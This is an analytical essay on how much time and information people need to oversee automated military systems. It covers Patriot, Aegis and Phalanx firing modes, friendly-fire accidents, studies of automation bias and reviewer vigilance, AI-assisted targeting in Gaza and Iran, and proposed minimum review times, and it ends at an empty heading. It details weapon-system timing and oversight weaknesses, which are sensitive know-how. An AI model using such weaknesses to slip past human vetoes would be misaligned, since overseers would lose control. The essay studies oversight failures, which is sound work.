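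A gun that engages at 1.5 km leaves even less time. From that distance, the slower missile hits the ship in five seconds and the faster one in about two. During a one-second delay, the faster missile covers 850 m, more than half the gun's range. A person can still control such a gun, but has to decide whether it may fire before the missile comes within range.

Detecting the missile sooner helps much more than deciding faster. Doubling the radar's height to 40 m extends the horizon only to 35 km, but a radar aircraft at 7,000 m has a horizon of about 354 km. The slower missile needs almost 20 minutes to cover that distance and the faster one 7 minutes. These times are upper limits, because the radar may not pick out a small missile among the waves at that range.

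### From operator approval to automatic fire

Air-defence systems have several operating modes because crews may face anything from slow drones to supersonic missiles. A system with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. The time the person has to stop it is the veto window. In both arrangements, the crew makes many of the important choices before any threat appears.

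Phalanx is a fast-firing 20 mm gun with its own radars that serves as a ship's last defence. In its manual mode for air targets, it finds and tracks an object and recommends firing, but an operator has to press the button. In automatic mode, it fires at any object approaching on a course that could hit the ship, at a speed within limits that the operators can adjust. It does not check whether an aircraft is friendly. The main human decision is therefore when to switch it to automatic, although an operator can still order it to hold fire.

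Aegis, which connects the radars, displays and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, lets the crew choose how much of the response to automate. The crew writes rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for how the system should respond to objects of a certain speed, height, course or identity. A rule may make Aegis raise an alert, prepare a launch for an operator to approve, or fire on its own at anything that matches. A ship can use cautious rules in peacetime and activate automatic ones when it expects an attack. A key-operated switch can block all missile launches, whatever rules are active.

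The US Army's Patriot defends bases and troops on land. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries use the system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, which leaves some time for a veto after launch.

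John Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. His main criticism is that automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the system fires at. The mode's rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and objects are much easier to mistake for one another. The Army's original guidance was against using automatic mode.

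The Army changed its practice during the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step. But he thinks the apparent success of automatic mode made the Army too confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He had set out the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his view is not just hindsight.

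### What it costs to hold fire

Several settings slow missile defence systems or stop them from firing. Each gives a person time to correct a mistake but reduces protection against a real attack.

| Setting | What has to happen before the system fires | Cost in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in manual mode | An operator presses a button | Part of the two to five seconds in which the gun can work |
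| Aegis with operator approval | An operator approves the launch | The chance of another shot, or of any shot at a fast missile |
| Aegis launch switch turned off | Someone turns a key | No missile defence until then |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | An operator authorises the engagement | Usually too slow for ballistic missiles |
| Patriot launchers on standby | The crew makes a launcher ready | The time this takes, on top of the decision |
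| Approval from a higher headquarters | Someone outside the battery gives permission | Often longer than a ballistic missile's whole time budget |

Whether a ship has time to consult a headquarters depends on the missile's speed. If consulting takes 30 seconds, a ship facing the slower missile in the earlier example still has 30 of its 60 seconds left, but against the faster missile the answer comes 18 seconds too late.

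Whether a crew should wait before firing depends largely on how many alarms are false. Suppose a crew has 100 objects on its screen that look like missiles and will fire at all of them unless it waits. Waiting lets the crew identify half of the friendly aircraft, but lets through one in twenty of the real missiles. If 90 of the objects are friendly aircraft, waiting saves 45 of them and lets through half a missile on average, so it is clearly right. If only 10 are friendly, waiting saves 5 aircraft but lets through 4.5 missiles, and is probably wrong, because each missile could kill many more people than an aircraft carries.

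### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The system sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence.

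Several faults had to coincide for this to happen. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use simpler, unencrypted IFF because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were flying where.

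The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the false classification and the destruction of the aircraft. The figures may cover different intervals, since the three minutes include the Patriot missile's flight.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is good evidence for slowing down in such a case, because waiting would have brought new information even if nobody had noticed an error. But the crew could not know that, and an anti-radiation missile travelling at 850 m/s would cover more than 25 km in 30 seconds. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

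The crew decided to launch, so a person was at least formally in the loop, but all their information about the object came from the system that had misclassified it. Under these conditions, human approval adds little protection, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

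Changing the criteria might have prevented the accident without any delay. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have given less protection against a type of missile that nobody expected Iraq to use.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

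This precaution failed eleven days after the first accident. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

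Patriot's newest interceptor uses its own radar in the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying nearby, killing the pilot. Hawley believes the crew may never have known for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The standby setting gave people extra time, but the order to take the launchers off standby was also, in effect, an order to fire. It would have been safer to require a separate approval to fire once the launchers were ready. This step would have delayed the response to a real ballistic missile by a few seconds.

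An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, since it held that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, because the crews had acted as the Army trained them to and shared a common but mistaken belief that the system was reliable. The case shows why a long veto window may be of little use. The director could have stopped the interceptor only if he had realised that the target was false, and the system still indicated that it was real.

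### How procedures changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, responded by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission could. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. The restriction therefore did no visible harm, but that is little evidence of how much harm it would have done under attack. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

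The 2003 record helps explain why the Air Force was so strict. Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed missiles, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true error rate could be well above or below two in eleven, but any rate near that is very high for pilots who must fly past the batteries every day.

Other changes slowed Patriot less. The Army added oversight of decisions to engage and taught crews to question the system's classifications, using examples like the accidents of 2003. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong, but he thought training was still too short for such a complex job. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures take no time when a missile is approaching, because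 people carry them out beforehand.

### USS Vincennes

The opposite error happened on 3 July 1988, when the system's data were correct and the crew misread them. The American Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. The captain approved the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

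The airliner was climbing, as the ship's recorded data showed, but crew members in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. The displays gave its altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a battle. An operator also linked the airliner to a military IFF code that probably came from another aircraft at the airport. According to a U.S. Naval Institute case study, the airliner's transponder was sending the code of a commercial flight.

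USS Vincennes sent warnings by radio, but on frequencies the pilot may not have been monitoring. The only warning he could not have mistaken as meant for someone else came from another American ship, USS Sides, 40 seconds before Vincennes fired. In that time, he would have had to hear it, understand that it was for him, and turn away.

The captain had longer than the Patriot crew. According to the Navy's investigation, he decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. That was enough time to check an altitude twice, but he was also directing a gun battle and relied on what his crew told him. Waiting would have been dangerous if the crew had been right, since the aircraft was covering about six miles a minute.

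In the Vincennes case, automatic identification based only on the recorded altitude and the civilian code might well have avoided the mistake. In the Tornado case, a person with better information might have overruled the machine. The two accidents therefore don't support a general preference for either human or automatic decisions. Vincennes does show that a few minutes and a human decision are not enough if nobody uses the time to check the data again. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on the human role in air defence, examines both accidents, along with the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

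### USS Gettysburg in December 2024

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two people in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

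Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators blamed the commanding officer's decision to shoot, which they called neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". So a person decided to fire, as on Vincennes. Automation still contributed, because the equipment that should have identified the jets was faulty and people thought it was working.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways and that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had often gone down. Nobody had properly reported these failures up the chain of command, and the crew on duty did not know the IFF was not working. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's displays showed the jets as "unknown", and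 someone who trusts the IFF will see an unknown object as a more serious threat.

Time pressure is harder to assess. Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. The Houthis had also responded to American air strikes that night earlier than the crew expected. A slower cruise missile in the earlier calculation leaves a crew about a minute. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Both would have left the crew less time to identify the jets.

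But the ship launched the second missile after the first had exploded, about a minute later. By then there was new evidence that something was wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and that the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The War Zone reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to stop. A mandatory pause after the first shot could have helped only if one of these warnings had reached the person deciding whether to fire again.

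U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification more to people than to equipment. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the crew did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But a naval officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It makes little sense to pick one cause, because the crew might have coped with the faults if they had known about them, and working equipment might have made up for the poor training.

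### Friendly fire in 2026

Later cases show that friendly fire can happen without an automated air-defence system. On the night of 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a ground-based system such as Patriot.

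Later reports pointed to a piloted aircraft instead. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cited a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three F-15Es, but The War Zone could not independently confirm it.

It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former pilot told the magazine that a missing signal would not have justified firing unless the aircraft had also shown hostile intent. Kuwaiti forces were tense after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), but they had an obvious reason to take credit.

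A single hasty shot is a weaker explanation when three aircraft were hit than when one was, because the Kuwaiti pilot could have reconsidered between attacks. But how long he had and what his instruments showed would be better evidence of the role of time pressure than the number of jets he hit.

On 4 December 2026, the US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports early indications that another American fighter shot it down. If this and the reports about the Kuwaiti fighter are right, slowing the automatic modes of Patriot or Aegis would not have prevented this loss or the three over Kuwait.

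## What a person can do before an automated action takes effect

A person can stop a machine that acts in milliseconds only if its designers made it wait or ask for approval first. Even then, the person may let a mistake through. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch. How well a supervisor catches mistakes depends on how much time they have, whether they are paying attention, and whether they have other information to check the machine against.

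### In, on and out of the loop

Besides the in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes of air-defence systems, a third arrangement leaves the human out of the loop. The system acts and nobody can stop it in time, perhaps because it has no override or because the radio link is down.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, uses terms for weapons that only roughly match the loop terms.

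| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Nearest term in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system does not act | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | The system acts | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | The system acts | Autonomous weapon system without an operator override |

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but the operator does not have to approve every later step, so a homing missile can count as semi-autonomous even though it finds its target by itself after launch. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input. According to an article in Just Security, people routinely confuse these terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when a weapon enters service.

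A system can also move from one arrangement to another, as Patriot does when its crew switches it to automatic mode and as any remotely supervised weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, since a weapon that needs approval becomes useless when the enemy jams the link. It adds that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest then, because nobody can recall the weapon.

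An inattentive supervisor does less harm in the loop, where the system must wait for approval, than on the loop, where it acts unless the supervisor stops it. This advantage disappears if the supervisor approves everything.

### When a veto works

A veto can succeed only if the veto window is long enough:

veto window > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice an alert, 12 to work out what the system is about to do and whether it is wrong, 3 to decide and 1 to press a button. If the system acts 10 seconds after the alert, this 18-second response comes 8 seconds too late to veto the action. Delaying each action by another 8 seconds would give the supervisor just enough time. But if 18 seconds is only the supervisor's typical time, the veto will still come too late about half the time, so the delay has to be long enough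 for slower responses too.

Time is one of three things a veto needs:

chance of stopping an error = chance of noticing it × chance of recognising it as an error × chance of acting in time

If a supervisor notices three errors in four, recognises half of those and acts in time on half of those they recognise, they stop about 19% of errors. A delay long enough for every veto to arrive in time raises this to 37.5%. Further delay alone will not help with the rest, because the supervisor either was not looking or could not tell that the machine was wrong. More time improves recognition only if the supervisor has something independent to check and uses the time to check it.

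### Drivers taking back control

Automated cars provide the best measurements of how long people need to intervene, because researchers can choose exactly when a simulated car hands control back. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages in individual tests ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent.

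*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied handovers without an emergency. In the experiment, 26 people rode in a simulated car at 70 mph (31 m/s), either watching the road or reading. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds for those watching and 6.1 for those reading. The slowest drivers took more than 20 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels over 600 m. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so these times describe comfortable handovers, but they also show that a window based on the typical driver would be far too short for the slowest.

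A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not understand the situation. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned drivers 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds responded sooner but generally drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off.

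Someone supervising a weapon or targeting software often has a harder job than these drivers. In most of these studies, an alarm told the driver to take over, and the driver could then see the road. A system that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter gives no such alarm, because nothing in its data indicates a mistake. The driving figures are therefore better treated as a minimum for this kind of supervision than as an estimate.

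### Watching for rare errors

Norman Mackworth studied lapses of attention for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators missed faint signals late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

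People can be worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is usually right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several simulated flying tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed to correct a fault, leaving the person to step in. People detected only about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did well in both cases. The failures were therefore easy enough to detect, and people probably missed them because of how they divided their attention.

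It is hard to have both a reliable machine and an alert supervisor. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand proposals and a reviewer sees 80 an hour, the reviewer will see a mistake every 12.5 hours on average, which is longer than most shifts. A longer veto window does little to help a reviewer whose attention has lapsed. Shorter shifts, fewer other tasks or deliberately planted errors would address the problem more directly.

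### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people both to miss problems that the machine does not mention and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), eighty students did a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The gauges were always correct. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Having correct, independent information in front of them did not ensure that they used it.

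Professionals can follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

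In a 2025 trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no planted errors, even though everyone had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Because both groups had advice, the trial does not show how the misled doctors would have done without any.

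In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft, then let them change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Brief training could therefore make an operator more trusting, though the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they had no commander and faced no enemy.

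### Making people wait

If people accept wrong advice partly because they are in a hurry, making them wait might help. The wait can come before they see the advice, so that they form their own view first, or afterwards, so that they have time to doubt it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a task about the nutritional content of meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants waited 30 seconds for the advice, some had to give their own answer first, and some saw the advice only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. This combined result doesn't show how much the 30-second wait achieved by itself. The designs that reduced over-reliance most also got the worst ratings from participants, which may explain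 why few products use them.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave people between 10 and 25 seconds after an AI's advice appeared to predict a student's results. With more time, they were more likely to reject a wrong suggestion. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a minimum review time, and it suggests that a few extra seconds can help. But the participants had all the relevant facts about each student on the screen and needed the time only to consider them.

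Forming an opinion first also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer who rejects more bad targets this way may also reject more good ones, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether it is worse to approve a bad target or reject a good one.

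### Speed and volume

A reviewer can run short of time because each action comes quickly or because there are too many of them. The number of reviewers needed is

reviewers = proposals per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

For a system that makes 80 proposals an hour, this gives:

| Time per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 6.7 |
| 30 minutes | 40 |

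If a system proposes 80 actions an hour and a single reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviewer gets through 12 and the queue grows by 68 every hour. Delaying each action doesn't stop the queue from growing. If actions go ahead when the delay runs out, most will take effect without any review. If they need approval, they will pile up, and someone will probably tell the reviewer to hurry. At 20 seconds each, the reviewer can clear an hour's proposals in about 27 minutes, and a manager who measures productivity by counting approvals will see a 15-fold improvement.

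A system can leave its supervisor plenty of time for any one decision and still overwhelm them by proposing too many actions. The remedies are more reviewers, fewer proposals, or a way to sort out the proposals that need a careful look. If the same software does the sorting, automation bias becomes a problem again.

### Target reviews in Gaza

With targeting software, a person usually decides whether to attack. Such software is a kind of decision-support system, which gives advice and information but doesn't act. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) examines how such systems reportedly worked in the Israeli military's campaign in Gaza. The paper relies on investigations published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024, which drew on anonymous military sources.

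According to these sources, automation raised the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, and the people who checked them felt pressure to keep up. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The investigations put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024 and said its analysts examine each target independently.

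If the account is right, the number of targets alone doesn't explain the short reviews. Reviewing 100 targets for five minutes each would take 500 minutes, about one person's working day. This comparison is rough, because the figures of 100 targets a day and 20 seconds per review come from separate investigations and may describe different systems. Lavender's lists may also have been much longer. But an army that can plan 100 air strikes a day can presumably spare a few more analysts, so the shortage of time was at least partly a choice.

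A longer wait would have achieved little if the reviewer still checked only whether the target was male. By Lavender's own standard, one in ten of the people listed would be there by mistake, and the men among them would pass that check as easily as militants.

### What is known about AI in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), American officials have confirmed that AI assisted with air strikes there. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing The Washington Post, reports that US forces used the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

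A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take three or four people working around the clock, and spending two hours on each would take more than 80. The length of the reviews is not public. Early in the war, even the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Pentagon told reporters that it was not looking to eliminate human oversight of attacks.

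On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike, but by mid-September the Pentagon had not released its findings. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped select the school. There is still no public answer, and Hehir notes that most of the blame has fallen on human error, so the strike can't be presented as a proven failure of AI.

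The school is an example of how independent information could help a reviewer. It stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside the compound. Satellite images show that it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. A reviewer could have studied an old map for an hour without finding the mistake, but a recent image or a short web search might have revealed it in minutes.

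### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Several witnesses argued that a person's approval of an automated action does not prove that the person controls it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

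Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more concerned with how a system fails and whether anyone can reconstruct its decisions afterwards than with how autonomous it is, which he thought the debate overemphasized. He said that systems that learn from data can give very different answers after a small change in what they observe, so a reviewer can't assume that a system that was right about one target will be right about a similar one.

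These were expert warnings, and no witness presented measurements of how often reviewers catch errors. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked whether the Pentagon was collecting such data on its thousands of strikes. A review of ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives reason to doubt that it was. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

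The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison probably had only seconds, less time than many of the reviewers discussed above, but he could see the man's face. A reviewer who saw only a target's coordinates and a score might have approved the shot even with several minutes to think.

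### Extending meaningful human control

Since about 2013, campaigners and diplomats have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they want to preserve in autonomous weapons. It means that a person has the time, information and authority to affect the outcome, and does more than press a button. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend this requirement to decision support. Their argument runs as follows:

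1. People must remain in control of the use of force partly because machines fail, and someone has to catch the failures.
2. A reviewer can catch them only with enough time, some understanding of the machine's output and the freedom to reject it.
3. Decision support at machine speed can take these conditions away, even though a person still makes the final decision.
4. The reasons for requiring meaningful control of autonomous weapons therefore apply to decision support too.

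Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two causes of time pressure. Sometimes the situation leaves little time, as with a nuclear missile that arrives within 30 minutes of launch. In other cases, commanders create the pressure by expecting people to keep up with the software, as they believe happened in Gaza.

AI that detects a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide only if checking its warning doesn't use up the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues argue that leaders must check whether the AI is right, because even a very accurate system could raise a rare false alarm with catastrophic results. If the AI detects a launch two minutes sooner but its opaque output takes three minutes longer to verify, leaders have one minute less to decide. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows whether verification would take longer than the time saved.

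Reviewers also have an incentive to agree with the machine, because they may be blamed personally if they wrongly override it but can blame the machine if they follow it. Amoroso and colleagues recommend making responsibilities explicit, training operators to question the output, and designing systems to slow down when a person must make a high-stakes judgement.

Their argument is strong against the claim that final human approval is enough. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is in war, because they describe the military evidence for automation bias as anecdotal and their main example depends on anonymous sources. They also leave open whether people make more mistakes with AI than without it. Feldstein pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which might have been useful at Minab. If careful use of AI reduces errors, a rule requiring people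 to spend the saved time on checking would keep this benefit, which a general ban on decision support would lose.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time for that judgement. A weapon can comply even if it selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one, so the directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way.

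The directive also sets firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

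An operator-supervised system does not need the senior approvals if it protects a crewed ship or base from attacks that leave very little time to respond, or that use so many weapons at once that they could overwhelm the defence. This exemption applies only if the system selects just objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets. The system must still meet the requirements on human judgement, testing and the operator's ability to intervene.

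The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. It covers software inside a weapon that finds or ranks targets for an operator, but probably not a separate program that lists targets for analysts. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would close this gap. In June 2026, a House committee took a narrower approach. Its version of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

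The policy may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. On 16 September, two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as in force. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive leaves "appropriate levels" undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. International rules may not provide a clearer requirement. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that at UN talks in September the American and Russian delegations got a draft changed to remove a requirement that people verify AI-selected targets.

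### A minimum review time

In *Hands on the Trigger*, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against time-critical attacks would be exempt. ARI argues that without a few seconds to process what is happening, an operator ends up approving everything. A legal minimum in seconds would also be easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because investigators could check the system's records for compliance.

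Five seconds is long enough for an operator to stop an attack they already know is wrong, but usually too short to find out that it is wrong. Many drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed longer than that just to take the wheel. Critics of the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza regard them as a formality, and ARI's rule would require only five seconds, although it applies to the moment of attack and not to the earlier selection of targets. A legal minimum could make things worse if commanders came to treat five seconds as the proper length of a review.

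The rule also doesn't limit how many proposals one operator can approve. An operator who spends five seconds on each proposal can get through 80 in less than seven minutes, and could legally approve more than 700 an hour.

A better minimum review time would depend on the decision and be based on tests. Designers could plant errors among realistic proposals, give trained operators different amounts of time and see how many errors they catch. If operators catch 40% in 20 seconds, 80% in three minutes and still 80% in ten minutes, three minutes is a sensible minimum, and operators would need better information to catch the rest. The review time would then limit how many proposals a given staff may handle. Such a rule would be harder to write into law than a single number, and opponents would still argue that any review lets a faster enemy win.

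### Limits set in advance

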